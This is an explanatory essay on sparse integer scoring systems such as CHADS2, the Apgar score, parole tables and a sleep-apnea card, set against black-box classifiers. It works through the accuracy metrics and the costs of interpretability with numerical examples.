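# Sparse integer scoring systems and black-box classifiers: interpretability and its cost in accuracy

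## Scoring systems, black boxes and how accuracy is measured

A scoring system is a rule that predicts an outcome by adding a few small whole numbers. A doctor, parole officer or loan clerk assigns points for a handful of facts about a person, adds them, and compares the total with a threshold or looks it up in a table of risks. Many researchers call such rules interpretable because anyone can compute and check a prediction by hand. They call a model a black box if a person cannot follow how it gets from inputs to a prediction, and they usually include kernel support vector machines, random forests and boosted trees in this class. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a scoring system gives up. It could lose accuracy because it uses few facts, because it allows only whole-number points, or because it only adds the points together.

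### One patient, from points to risk

CHADS2 estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Rudin and Ustun, in *Optimized Scoring Systems*, call it arguably the most widely used predictive model in medicine. Both develop software for fitting scoring systems to data and argue for using it in place of black boxes. The name CHADS2 comes from the initials of the risk factors it scores. Congestive heart failure, hypertension, age 75 or over and diabetes earn 1 point each. A previous stroke or transient ischemic attack (TIA, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply) earns 2.

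A 78-year-old woman who has high blood pressure and had a TIA two years ago, but has neither heart failure nor diabetes, would score 4 points: 1 for her blood pressure, 1 for her age and 2 for the TIA. The table below gives the stroke rate for that total.

| CHADS2 score | Strokes per 100 patient-years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.2–3.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.0–3.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.1–5.1 |
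| 3 | 5.9 | 4.6–7.3 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 6.3–11.1 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 8.2–17.5 |
| 6 | 18.2 | 10.5–27.4 |

So we would expect eight or nine strokes in a year among 100 patients like her who received no anti-clotting treatment. If she had not had the TIA, she would score 2, and we would expect four.

The rates come from Gage, Waterman, Shannon and colleagues (2001), in *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke*. They followed 1,733 Medicare patients aged 65 to 95 who had left hospital without a prescription for warfarin, an anti-clotting drug. Over 2,121 patient-years, 94 of them returned to hospital with a stroke. With so few strokes across seven scores, the rate for a score of 6 is very uncertain. Each rate is about 1.46 times the one before, which suggests that the rates come from a smooth curve fitted to all the patients, not from seven separate counts. Rudin and Ustun print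 the same numbers as one-year risks in percent. This is a slight simplification, because at a constant rate of 18.2 strokes per 100 patient-years, about 16.6% of patients would have a stroke within the year.

A *feature* is one input to a model, such as "age 75 or over", and usually takes the value 1 if true and 0 if false. A scoring system multiplies each feature by a number, its *coefficient*, and adds the results. These coefficients are the points, which in CHADS2 are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. A model is *sparse* if it uses few features, meaning that few of its coefficients are nonzero. *Model size* is the number of nonzero coefficients, so CHADS2 has size five.

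CHADS2 is a *risk score*, because a table converts its total into a probability or rate. Other scoring systems stop at a yes or no. Rudin and Ustun give one of each kind for the same task, predicting whether a released prisoner will face arrest within three years. The yes-or-no card gives 2 points for release between the ages of 18 and 24, 2 for five or more prior arrests and 1 for a prior misdemeanor arrest. It subtracts 1 for having no prior arrests and 1 for release at 40 or older. It predicts an arrest if the total exceeds the *threshold*, which is 1. The risk score for the same outcome has slightly different items, each worth 1 point or −1, and a table that runs from 11.9% at a total of −1 to 95.3% at a total of 4. A formula generates that table:

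risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − 1))

A total of 1 gives a predicted risk of exactly 50%, and a total of 2 gives 73.1%. The user needs only the table, but its entries are calculated from a curve, so the share of people scoring 2 who are actually arrested may not be 73.1%.

### Where the points came from

The sociologist Ernest Burgess produced an early and influential score in 1928. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes how Burgess took the records of 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons and sorted them by 21 items, including type of offense, number of associates and nationality. A parolee earned one point for every item on which his category had a lower violation rate than parolees overall, so a higher total indicated a lower risk of violation. Of the men with 16 to 21 points, 1.5% violated parole, compared with 76% of those with 2 to 4 points.

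Critics objected almost at once that giving every item one point ignores how much better some items predict than others. George Vold tested the objection on 1,192 Minnesota cases in 1931 and found that weighted and unweighted scores ranked the men in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Twenty years later Lloyd Ohlin showed that a table with 12 items predicted as well as one with Burgess's 21, and the Illinois State Prison switched to 12. Researchers were thus studying whether simple points and fewer items reduced accuracy decades before random forests existed.

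The best-known early score in medicine is the anesthesiologist Virginia Apgar's, published in *A Proposal for a New Method of Evaluation of the Newborn Infant* (Apgar, 1953). She listed every objective sign of a baby's condition at birth and kept five that staff could judge without interfering with care: heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and color. Staff give each sign 0, 1 or 2 points one minute after birth. Nine of the 65 babies with a total of 0 to 2 died, against 2 of the 182 with 3 to 7 and 1 of the 772 with 8 or more. Apgar chose the points by judgment and used the deaths only to check them. She found color "by far the most unsatisfactory sign", but gave it the same weight as heart rate, which she thought the most important.

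Intensive-care units adopted longer scores. *A comparison of severity of illness scoring systems* (1995) describes the APACHE score, the shorter Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS) of 1984, which performed about as well, and APACHE II, which followed in 1985. Le Gall, Lemeshow and Saulnier (1993) used far more data for the second version of SAPS, presented in *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)*. They developed the score on 65% of 13,152 patients from 137 units in 12 countries and checked it on the rest.

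The developers of these two successors chose the points in different ways. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, report that a group of experts agreed on the cut-offs for APACHE II. For SAPS II, Le Gall and his co-authors ran a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each feature a decimal coefficient and converts the weighted sum into a probability. They then multiplied each coefficient by 10 and rounded it, so a coefficient of 0.73, for example, would become 7 points. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes expert knowledge and rounded regression as the two traditional approaches, and methods that fit whole-number points directly to data as a recent development.

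CHADS2 does not fit neatly into either group, because its points were set by judgment about published relative risks. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, credit the points to a panel of experts, whereas Gage and colleagues describe a merger of two existing stroke schemes. They gave 2 points to an earlier stroke or TIA because it raises the risk of another by an amount "commensurate to 2 other risk factors combined".

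David Durand studied the traits of good and bad borrowers for the National Bureau of Economic Research in *Risk Elements in Consumer Instalment Financing* (1941). The firm Fair Isaac later turned the idea into a commercial product for lenders. Poon's *What Lenders See* (2012) dates the firm's first scorecards to 1958, when it supplied a finance company in St. Louis. Fair Isaac's analysts photographed old loan files in branch offices, worked out statistically which answers were associated with default, and printed the resulting points on a card. Clerks did the sums without a calculating machine, so the scorecards were kept sparse and used whole numbers. Ten to twelve questions were ideal, and multiplication caused trouble. On a sample card from 1977, an applicant with no bank account gets 10 points, one with a savings account 20, and one with both savings and checking 34. Two or more bad reports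 from a credit bureau subtract 40 points.

### What makes a model a black box

A scoring system that answers yes or no belongs to a larger family, the linear classifiers. All of them have the form

sign(w·x + b)

where x is the list of a person's feature values, w is the list of coefficients, w·x is the weighted sum and b is a constant. A positive result means yes and a negative one no. For the arrest card above, w holds the points and b is −1, because the total must exceed 1. Nothing in the formula requires whole numbers or few features. A linear classifier may have 500 coefficients with six decimals each. Even so, each feature has one number attached to it, and a reader can see which way that feature pushes the prediction and how hard.

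A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. In its kernel form it predicts with

sign(Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b)

The sum runs over training examples, the past cases from which the machine learned. For past case i, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the outcome, and αᵢ is a weight assigned in training, which is zero for many cases. The kernel K measures how similar the past case xᵢ is to the new case x. A common choice is K = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), which equals 1 for identical cases and shrinks toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. The prediction is a weighted vote of past cases in which the most similar ones count most. Because the weights belong to people in the training data, the formula has no coefficient for age or blood pressure.

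A small example shows why no single number of points can represent a feature. Suppose there are two yes-or-no features and four stored cases, with α = 1 for each, γ = 1 and b = 0. The two cases that have exactly one of the features are positive, and the two that have both or neither are negative. For a new person with neither feature, the sum is −0.40, and adding feature 1 raises it to +0.40, which changes the prediction from no to yes. For a person who already has feature 2, adding feature 1 lowers the sum from +0.40 to −0.40, which changes the prediction from yes to no.

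If K is the dot product xᵢ·x, the sum Σ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) rearranges into (Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ)·x, where the bracket is a list of coefficients w. A linear SVM's weights can therefore be read like those of any other linear classifier. Rudin and Ustun name support vector machines among the black boxes without distinguishing linear SVMs from kernel SVMs, but the label fits kernel SVMs much better.

Two other methods on their list build on decision trees, which are branching sequences of questions that end in a prediction. A random forest grows many trees, often hundreds, each on a random resample of the training data. At each branch, a tree can choose from only a few randomly selected features. The forest then averages the trees' predictions or takes a majority vote.

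Boosting grows trees, usually small ones, one after another, and fits each new tree to the errors that remain after the earlier trees. The prediction is a weighted sum of the trees' outputs, so a single feature can affect it through hundreds of branches with different cut-offs.

The opacity of such a model depends partly on how many inputs it has. A clinic that trained a kernel SVM on the five CHADS2 items could print the model's prediction for every possible patient on one sheet, since five yes-or-no features allow only 32 combinations. Thirty such features allow more than a billion combinations.

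These formulas also suggest how to trace a loss of accuracy to its source. Scoring systems and linear SVMs both add up weighted features, so a difference in their accuracy on the same data mostly reflects the scoring system's restriction to few features and whole-number points. The difference between a linear and a kernel SVM reflects the accuracy lost by restricting the model to addition. Studies that report a single gap between a five-item score and a random forest combine these two effects.

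A person may be unable to follow a model because it is too complex or because it is secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts and parole boards use to predict reoffending, is proprietary. Rudin and Ustun describe the case of Glen Rodriguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score and had little means of finding out how it had been calculated. He would have faced the same obstacle if the formula had been simple. Fair Isaac's scorecards were simple enough for a clerk to follow every step, but applicants could not do the same because the firm advised lenders not to advertise the point values, in case applicants adjusted their answers. A random forest with published code, by contrast, is open to everyone but impossible to work through by hand. Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy but does little about complexity. The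 remaining options are a simpler model or a post-hoc explanation, which is a separate and usually approximate account of a prediction that the black box has already made.

### How to measure accuracy

Suppose researchers try a risk score on 200 people whose data played no part in building it. The counts are invented.

| Score | Had the outcome | Did not | Predicted risk | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
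| 0 | 4 | 76 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 6 | 54 | 15% | 10% |
| 2 | 12 | 28 | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 18 | 2 | 70% | 90% |
| Total | 40 | 160 | | |

Suppose the rule predicts the outcome for anyone who scores 2 or more. It correctly flags 30 of the 40 people who had the outcome, a *true positive rate* (also called sensitivity) of 75%. It also flags 30 of the 160 who did not, a *false positive rate* of about 19%. Specificity is the share of those 160 that it correctly leaves unflagged, about 81%. The *test error* is the share of all cases that the rule gets wrong, here 10 misses and 30 false alarms out of 200, or 20%.

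A rule that predicted "no" for everyone would also have a test error of 20%. When an outcome is rare, even a useless model can have a low test error, so the error should be compared with a baseline. In 1949, Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan compared 22 published parole tables with a blanket prediction from the overall violation rate. According to Schuessler, the tables reduced errors by only 16% on average. This makes the finding that 12 items did as well as 21 less impressive, because there was little predictive power to lose by dropping items.

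Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more people who had the outcome. With a threshold of 3 or more, the invented score has a true positive rate of 45% and a false positive rate of about 1%. With a threshold of 1 or more, the rates are 90% and 52.5%. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots these two rates against each other at every threshold, and the area under it, the *AUC*, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The AUC equals the probability that a random person who had the outcome scores higher than a random person who did not, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. In the table, the 40 people who had the outcome and the 160 who did not form 6,400 pairs. The person with the outcome scores higher in 4,860 pairs, and 1,000 are ties, so the AUC is 5,360 / 6,400, or 0.84.

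The formula that Ustun and Rudin print gives no credit for ties, which would lower the same score to 0.76. Scoring systems produce many ties because they have few possible totals, whereas a random forest or kernel SVM produces far fewer. A comparison between them is fair only if each tie gets half credit.

Gage and colleagues report a c statistic of 0.82 for CHADS2, compared with 0.68 and 0.74 for the two schemes they made it from. "C statistic" is the medical name for the same kind of measure. Rudin and Ustun consider 0.8 excellent for most of the problems they study.

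AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted risk in the table would not change the AUC, but it would mislead a patient deciding about treatment. *Calibration error* measures this kind of mistake as the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency, with each score weighted by the number of people who have it. In the table the gaps are 0, 5, 10 and 20 percentage points for 80, 60, 40 and 20 people, which averages to 5.5 points. A model that gave all 200 people a risk of 20% would have a calibration error of zero but would not separate higher-risk people from lower-risk ones, which is why Ustun and Rudin report AUC alongside calibration error.

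These figures mean little if they are calculated on the same cases used to build the model. The counts in Burgess's parole table give an AUC of about 0.79, but Burgess used the same records to decide which categories earned a point, so the AUC overstates the score's accuracy. Gage and colleagues took the points for CHADS2 from earlier schemes, which makes their measure of how well it ranks patients more reliable. However, they calculated the stroke rates in the CHADS2 table from the same patients the rates describe, so the table doesn't show how well those rates predict strokes in new patients.

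With plenty of data, researchers can set some aside for testing, as the developers of SAPS II did. With less, they use *cross-validation*. In the five-fold version, they divide the data into five equal parts, or folds, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been used once for testing. They report the average result and usually the spread. The spread matters when two models differ by a point or two, because a gap smaller than the variation between folds may be due to chance.

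Cross-validation draws every fold from the same place and period, so it can't show whether predictions will hold later. Michael Hakeem checked a 1938 Illinois parole table against 1,108 people paroled in the next two years and found violation rates consistently below the predicted ones, by about 13% on average. Cross-validation on the older records could not have revealed this. A general decline in violations can leave the AUC unchanged, because the scores may still rank people equally well, even though the risk table now overstates the risk at every score.

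## Why few, small, whole-number coefficients are easier to read and check

Supporters of scoring systems say that a person can use one, but not a kernel SVM, to work out a prediction by hand, compare factors, see how the answer would change if a fact were different, spot a wrong entry, and object to a factor that should not count. Using few features helps with some of these tasks, and whole-number points, addition and restrictions on sign help with others, so we should look at each property separately before asking how much accuracy is lost.

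In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that researchers use "interpretable" for several different ideas and often don't say which one they mean. Lipton describes three kinds of transparency. A model has *simulatability* if a person can use the inputs and coefficients to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each input, coefficient and calculation makes sense on its own. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method, for example whether we can prove that it will reach a single best solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these distinctions and calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept".

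The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three levels of transparency as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. That seems too strong, because a person could add up the points on a card with five lines labeled V1 to V5 without being able to judge whether those points were sensible.

Lipton also denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature. A compact neural network could be easier to follow than a very deep tree or a linear model with thousands of coefficients. The argument for scoring systems therefore has to rest on their small size and plain features rather than on linearity alone.

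### Twenty-four kinds of patient

Obstructive sleep apnea is a disorder in which a sleeper's airway repeatedly closes. In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, Ustun and Rudin (2015) describe a screening score for apnea they built with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital. Their data covered 1,922 patients, 76.9% of whom had apnea, and included 33 yes-or-no features on health and sleep habits.

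The doctors set three conditions. The score had to catch as many cases as possible while raising a false alarm for at most 20% of patients without apnea. It could use no more than five features, so that other doctors could grasp it quickly. And no coefficient could contradict what doctors already knew about a risk factor, so hypertension, for example, could not lower the score. Ustun and Rudin then ran SLIM (short for Supersparse Linear Integer Model), a method that searches directly for accurate whole-number points, and allowed it points between −10 and 10. It produced this card:

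| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index (BMI) 30 or over | 2 |
| BMI 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

The card predicts apnea if the total exceeds 1. Age, hypertension and sex each take two values and BMI falls into three bands, so the card distinguishes only 24 kinds of patient. The next table gives the total and the prediction for each.

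| Patient | BMI under 30 | BMI 30 to under 40 | BMI 40 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man under 60, no hypertension | 0, no | 2, yes | 4, yes |
| Man 60 or over, no hypertension | 4, yes | 6, yes | 8, yes |
| Man under 60, hypertension | 4, yes | 6, yes | 8, yes |
| Man 60 or over, hypertension | 8, yes | 10, yes | 12, yes |
| Woman under 60, no hypertension | −6, no | −4, no | −2, no |
| Woman 60 or over, no hypertension | −2, no | 0, no | 2, yes |
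| Woman under 60, hypertension | −2, no | 0, no | 2, yes |
| Woman 60 or over, hypertension | 2, yes | 4, yes | 6, yes |

Ustun and Rudin report that working through typical cases helped the doctors put the model into words. For a man, their rule predicts apnea if he is 60 or over, has hypertension, or has a BMI of 30 or more. For a woman, it predicts apnea if her BMI is 40 or more and she is also 60 or over or has hypertension. The rule matches the card for all 12 kinds of men, but it leaves out women who are 60 or over with hypertension and a BMI under 40. The card predicts apnea for these women because they score 2 or 4. The correct rule for women is shorter and predicts apnea for those with any two of age 60 or over, hypertension, and a BMI of 40 or more.

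Anyone can find this mistake in a few minutes with a pencil, which is a good argument for the card. But the sleep specialists who asked for the model and the researchers who built it both missed it. Simulatability requires only that a person can compute every prediction, which does not guarantee that they understand the model as a whole correctly.

### What each property lets a person do

The table above is possible because the card is sparse. With all 33 features it would need more than 8 billion cells, even if every coefficient were 1.

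Fewer features also mean fewer entries to get wrong. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes this point about the reoffending tool COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin calculates that if people make a mistake in 1% of entries, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one. If mistakes are independent, the figure is about 73% for 130 entries and 5% for five. But each mistake has a larger effect on a short card. Among the 12 pairs of patients who differ only in hypertension, entering it wrongly changes the prediction in 4. The mistake may be easier to notice, though. A slim man of 45 can score no more than 4, so a doctor who sees a total of 8 knows that something is wrong.

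A short list also makes it obvious what a model leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but many may not know they should. A doctor with the apnea card can see that it leaves out snoring and can consider a report of loud snoring separately. It is harder to say how much to add for it, because heavy snorers may tend to be older, heavier and male. The card already counts those traits, so a doctor who adds points for snoring may count the same risk twice.

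Rudin and Ustun both justify sparsity by saying that people can handle only "7 ± 2" items at once, citing a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. Miller was writing about how many items people can hold in short-term memory and how many levels of a stimulus, such as the pitch of a tone, they can tell apart. He did not study people reading models, and someone using a printed card has to remember only a running total. Rudin also cites a later paper by Nelson Cowan that puts the limit nearer four. The five-line apnea card would exceed that limit, yet anyone can use it. There are good reasons to prefer short cards, but we can't tell from memory research how short they should be. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (Ustun and Rudin, 2014) also acknowledges a concern that very sparse models oversimplify complicated problems.

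Whole numbers make the sums easy, and they also mean that the printed card is exactly the model. Printed decimals usually are not. Ustun and Rudin also fitted the apnea data with the lasso, a form of logistic regression whose penalty pushes many coefficients to zero, and with a close relative called the elastic net. The elastic net's formula was:

0.03 × snoring + 0.02 × hypertension − 0.09 × female − 0.02

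For a man who has hypertension but does not snore, this comes to exactly zero. A reader can't tell what the model predicts for him, because the answer depends on digits that the authors rounded away. Decimals do not always cause trouble, however. The lasso's formula was:

0.13 × snoring + 0.12 × hypertension − 0.26 × female − 0.17

With a little arithmetic, a reader can work out that this model predicts apnea only for men who both snore and have hypertension. Because the model has only three features, decimal coefficients make the arithmetic only slightly harder.

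Ustun and Rudin also credit whole numbers with "expository power". They argue that people are bad at judging how three or more variables relate to each other, and that small points make it easier to compare one factor with another. On the apnea card, being 60 or over counts as much as hypertension and twice as much as a BMI of 35. These comparisons are rough, because in a scoring system that gives only a yes or no, different sets of points fit the data equally well if they put each person on the same side of the threshold. If the card subtracted 5 points for being female instead of 6, all 24 predictions would stay the same. The points in a risk score mean more, because each one changes the predicted risk. In the formula for the arrest score in the previous section, every additional point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

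A scoring system only adds points, so each feature changes the total by the same amount for every patient. This makes it easy to work out how changing a feature would affect the prediction. A woman of 65 with hypertension and a BMI of 32 scores 4. Without hypertension, she would score 0 and the prediction would change. If she instead lost enough weight to bring her BMI below 30, she would score 2 and the prediction would stay the same.

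Some researchers propose giving people affected by a black box a counterfactual explanation, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified for the loan." Rudin objects that there are usually several ways to qualify, and the lender cannot know which is easiest for a particular applicant. A card that lists the points lets applicants compare all the ways themselves. It also helps people who want to game the score. Lipton's example is a borrower who improves a credit rating by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which does not make the borrower any more able to repay. Rudin replies that a score people can game this way was probably a bad measure already. That may be true, but lenders will not always have a better one.

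People can also object to a particular line. A woman needs 8 points from age, blood pressure and weight before the card predicts apnea, whereas a man needs only 2. A doctor may think this difference is too large, and can see from the card exactly what to dispute. The card also predicts apnea for every man from his sixtieth birthday onward, even if he is slim and healthy. Such an overnight jump in risk is implausible, and comes from turning age into a yes-or-no feature.

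The doctors' third condition, on signs, was meant to prevent the objection that a score is easy to understand but hard to believe. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* takes an example from Stefan Rüping, who wrote a thesis on interpretable models: everyone understands the statement "rhinoceroses can fly", but nobody believes it. Experts will not use a score that gives a known risk factor the wrong sign. If their knowledge is right, restricting the signs may even improve accuracy.

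Requiring coefficients to have the expected sign can also hide problems in the data. Lipton describes a model by Rich Caruana and colleagues that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but using the model to decide who needed treatment would have been dangerous. A rule that asthma could only add risk would have prevented the strange coefficient, but it would also have removed the clue that treatment had distorted the data. It may be better to fit a model without restrictions first, and to restrict signs only after finding out what caused any surprising ones.

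### What the apnea card costs in accuracy

Ustun and Rudin compared SLIM with eight other methods by ten-fold cross-validation. Three of the eight, which build trees or lists of rules, never got the false positive rate down to the 20% the doctors wanted. The table gives the results for SLIM and the other five. Ridge regression is another form of logistic regression, with a penalty that shrinks coefficients but does not remove them.

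| Method | Model size | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 5 | 61.4% | 20.9% |
| Lasso | 3 | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Elastic net | 3 | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Linear SVM | 31 | 62.7% | 19.8% |
| Ridge regression | 30 | 66.0% | 20.6% |
| Kernel SVM | all 33 features | 64.3% | 20.8% |

The kernel SVM's true positive rate was 2.9 percentage points higher than SLIM's, at almost the same false positive rate. About 1,478 of the patients had apnea, so the difference is roughly 43 people. This is small compared with the variation between folds, where the true positive rate ranged from 55.5% to 68.8% for SLIM and from 59.2% to 71.1% for the kernel SVM.

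Ridge regression, a linear model, gave the best result, so there is no sign in these data that restricting the model to addition reduced accuracy. The 4.6-point gap between ridge regression and SLIM, about 68 patients, must come mainly from SLIM's limit of five features, its whole-number points and its restrictions on sign. The study does not show how much each contributed.

The comparison may be biased in both directions. Ustun and Rudin chose the settings for the other methods by looking at results on the test folds, which they acknowledge may have favored those methods. However, they tried 25 values of the kernel SVM's main penalty but report no search over γ, which controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. The kernel SVM might have done better with a well-chosen γ.

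Besides SLIM, only the lasso and the elastic net met all three of the doctors' conditions, and both caught far fewer cases. SLIM caught 61.4% and the lasso 29.3%, but this gap exaggerates SLIM's advantage because the lasso also raised far fewer false alarms. The elastic net, which caught 44.2% with a false positive rate of 18.8%, is a closer comparison. When Ustun and Rudin dropped the limit on features, the lasso and the elastic net needed at least eight features to match SLIM's true positive rate. So among very short models, how the coefficients were chosen made more difference than switching from SLIM to a kernel SVM.

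None of these models would be much use for ruling out apnea in this clinic. At SLIM's rates, about 922 of the 1,922 patients would get a "no", and about 571 of them (62%) would have apnea. A "yes" is more informative, because about 91% of the patients who got one would have apnea. Predicting apnea for everyone would give a lower test error than SLIM (23% versus about 35%) but would exceed the doctors' limit on false alarms.

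### Four ways to avoid a poisonous mushroom

The apnea models differ in both accuracy and readability, which makes it hard to judge readability alone. Ustun and Rudin also used a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, described by 113 yes-or-no features, on which several methods, including the kernel SVM, made no errors in cross-validation.

The SLIM card has five lines. A green spore print adds 4 points, and a stalk grooved above the ring and growing in clusters add 2 each. Broad gills subtract 2, and having no odor or smelling of almond or anise subtracts 4. The lasso's formula has 21 terms and a constant, with coefficients from −8.61 to 10.86, and three of the terms have coefficients that round to 0.00. A decision tree for the same task has nine leaves, and a rule list has seven rules.

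Few people would choose to use the lasso's formula by hand, but the choice between the other three models is closer. Ustun and Rudin prefer the card because a tree or a list of rules makes it hard to compare how much different features matter. That preference is reasonable for someone studying mushrooms, but someone who just wants to know whether to eat one may prefer the rule list. One of its rules classifies any mushroom that smells of something other than almond or anise as poisonous, which covers 3,796 cases with a single question. The card makes the same predictions for those mushrooms, but a reader has to work out that no combination of the other lines can change the answer.

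As Lipton notes in discussing simulatability, one prediction from a tree can take far fewer steps than the whole model contains, because each case follows only one branch, whereas in a scoring system every line counts toward every total. Rudin describes an extreme case in lending, where a model might contain hundreds of rules and reject any applicant who meets one of them. Nobody could take in the whole model, but the lender would need to show a rejected applicant only the rule that applied.

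The mushroom card also seems to contain a misprint. As published, it classes a mushroom as poisonous if the total exceeds 3. A foul-smelling mushroom with none of the other listed features scores 0 and would count as safe, which contradicts the rule list. A threshold of −3 removes the contradiction, so the published 3 is probably missing a minus sign.

*Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* contains a similar mistake. Its two-line card for breast tumors adds 4 times the score for uniformity of cell size to 2 times the score for bare nuclei, and calls the tumor benign if the total exceeds 17. The label is almost certainly reversed, because high values of both features count toward malignancy in an earlier card by the same researchers and a co-author, in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems* (Ustun, Tracà and Rudin, 2013). The model has a test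 error of 3.4%, but a doctor who followed the card as printed would misclassify about 97% of tumors.

A reader can catch both slips by working through one or two cases, whereas a wrong digit in the lasso's 21 terms could easily go unnoticed. But someone still has to check the card, and the people who knew the models best missed both these slips and the faulty apnea rule.

### A score with a surprising sign

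Ustun and colleagues also fitted a score to data on 558 young people raised in foster homes and other care outside the family. It predicts whether they will commit a violent crime:

score = −10 × petty theft + 9 × weapon use − 9 × employment − 1

The model's three features record whether a person has ever stolen something minor, used a weapon or held a job, with 1 for yes. It predicts violence if the score is positive. Only one of the eight possible combinations gives a positive score, so the model predicts violence only for a young person who has used a weapon, has never had a job and has no history of petty theft.

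Put that way, the model is a single rule, and the sizes of the points don't matter. Points of −1, 1 and −1 with no constant would give the same eight predictions. The difference between the 10 and the 9 therefore doesn't show that petty theft matters slightly more than weapon use.

The sign of the theft term is stranger, because stealing something turns a prediction of violence into a prediction of none. The term changes the prediction only for people who have used a weapon and never had a job, so its sign reflects a pattern in that group, which may be small, and doesn't show that petty theft goes with less violence in general. A judge or social worker could see at once that theft counts in a person's favor and refuse to use the score. A kernel SVM could contain the same pattern without anyone noticing.

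A longer paper by Ustun and colleagues gives a second, 14-feature score built from the same survey. In that score, stealing something worth more than $50 adds 5 points. The two theft features are not identical, but a reader who took their signs as facts about theft would draw opposite conclusions from the two scores.

The longer card also shows that a single line can mislead, even when every line is in plain English and every number is whole. No one line gives the full effect of having no father or stepfather. One line adds 1 point if the person has neither, and another subtracts 10 if the person is also female, so the score falls by 9 for a young woman. For a young man it rises by 2, because a further line for males adds another point.

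Neither score comes with good evidence that it works. Only 19% of the young people committed a violent crime, so predicting "no" for everyone would be wrong about 19% of the time. In the shorter paper, none of the seven methods tested did better. SLIM had a test error of 20.1%, and the best two, an SVM and the elastic net, had 19.5%.

The researchers gave more weight to missed cases when they built the 14-feature card. It caught 69% of the people who became violent and correctly cleared 44% of the others, compared with 62% and 79% for a decision tree with 93 nodes. In a group of 100 such young people, the card would catch about 13 of the 19 who became violent and wrongly flag 45 others, while the tree would catch about 12 and wrongly flag 17. Ustun and colleagues rejected the tree as too large to use or understand, and argued that missing a violent person is the worse mistake. But the test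 set had only about 21 violent people, so the card caught only one or two more of them than the tree did. Choosing the shorter model therefore means accepting many more false alarms for a small gain in cases caught.

### Points are not causes

Signs like these can arise whenever features go together. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, which can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Some invented numbers show how:

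| Group | Vaccinated: flu cases | Unvaccinated: flu cases |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 20 of 80 (25%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Younger people | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 21 of 100 (21%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Vaccinated people do better in both age groups but worse overall, because most of them are old. A score would therefore subtract points for vaccination if it included age, but add points if it left age out.

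This is a particular problem for sparse models. Dropping a feature does not remove its influence from the data, so the points for the remaining features come to reflect it. A limit of five features therefore makes a card easier to read but each line harder to interpret. The sign restrictions in the apnea study prevent points with implausible signs, but the points still do not measure cause and effect.

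When features are correlated, different sets of points can also fit the data equally well. Ustun and colleagues give an example with two cases and two features. The positive case has the values −1 and 1, and the negative case has 1 and −1. A model that uses only the first feature, with a coefficient of −1, classifies both cases correctly, and so does a model that uses only the second, with a coefficient of +1. Two analysts could therefore present different one-line cards, and the data would give no reason to prefer either.

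Rudin accepts that the weights in a purely predictive model do not show causes, and sees an advantage in having many equally good models, because an expert can pick the one that makes most sense. This helps in building a card that people will accept, but if the expert chose the card because the signs of its weights looked plausible, their plausibility is no longer evidence that the model has found something true. The card's "what if" answers only show how its prediction would change, so finding out what would happen if a patient changed something requires an experiment or a causal study.

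Lipton also objects that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of neural networks. In one of Lipton's studies, on hospital records over time, linear models approached a neural network's accuracy only when they used features that were hard to interpret. A model with ten such features might be impossible to discuss with a doctor, even if it were easy to compute. The objection hardly applies to the apnea card, whose only engineered features are a few cut-offs. It matters more for images, sound and long sequences of measurements. Rudin largely agrees. She makes her case mainly for data with naturally meaningful features, and says that sparsity makes no sense when the features are pixels.

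### Explaining a black box instead

A hospital could also keep the kernel SVM and add a post-hoc explanation of each prediction. Rudin argues against doing this for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, the hospital could use the explanation instead. An imperfect explanation, such as one that agrees with the model on 90% of cases, misdescribes the model on the rest, and the user may have no way to tell which cases those are.

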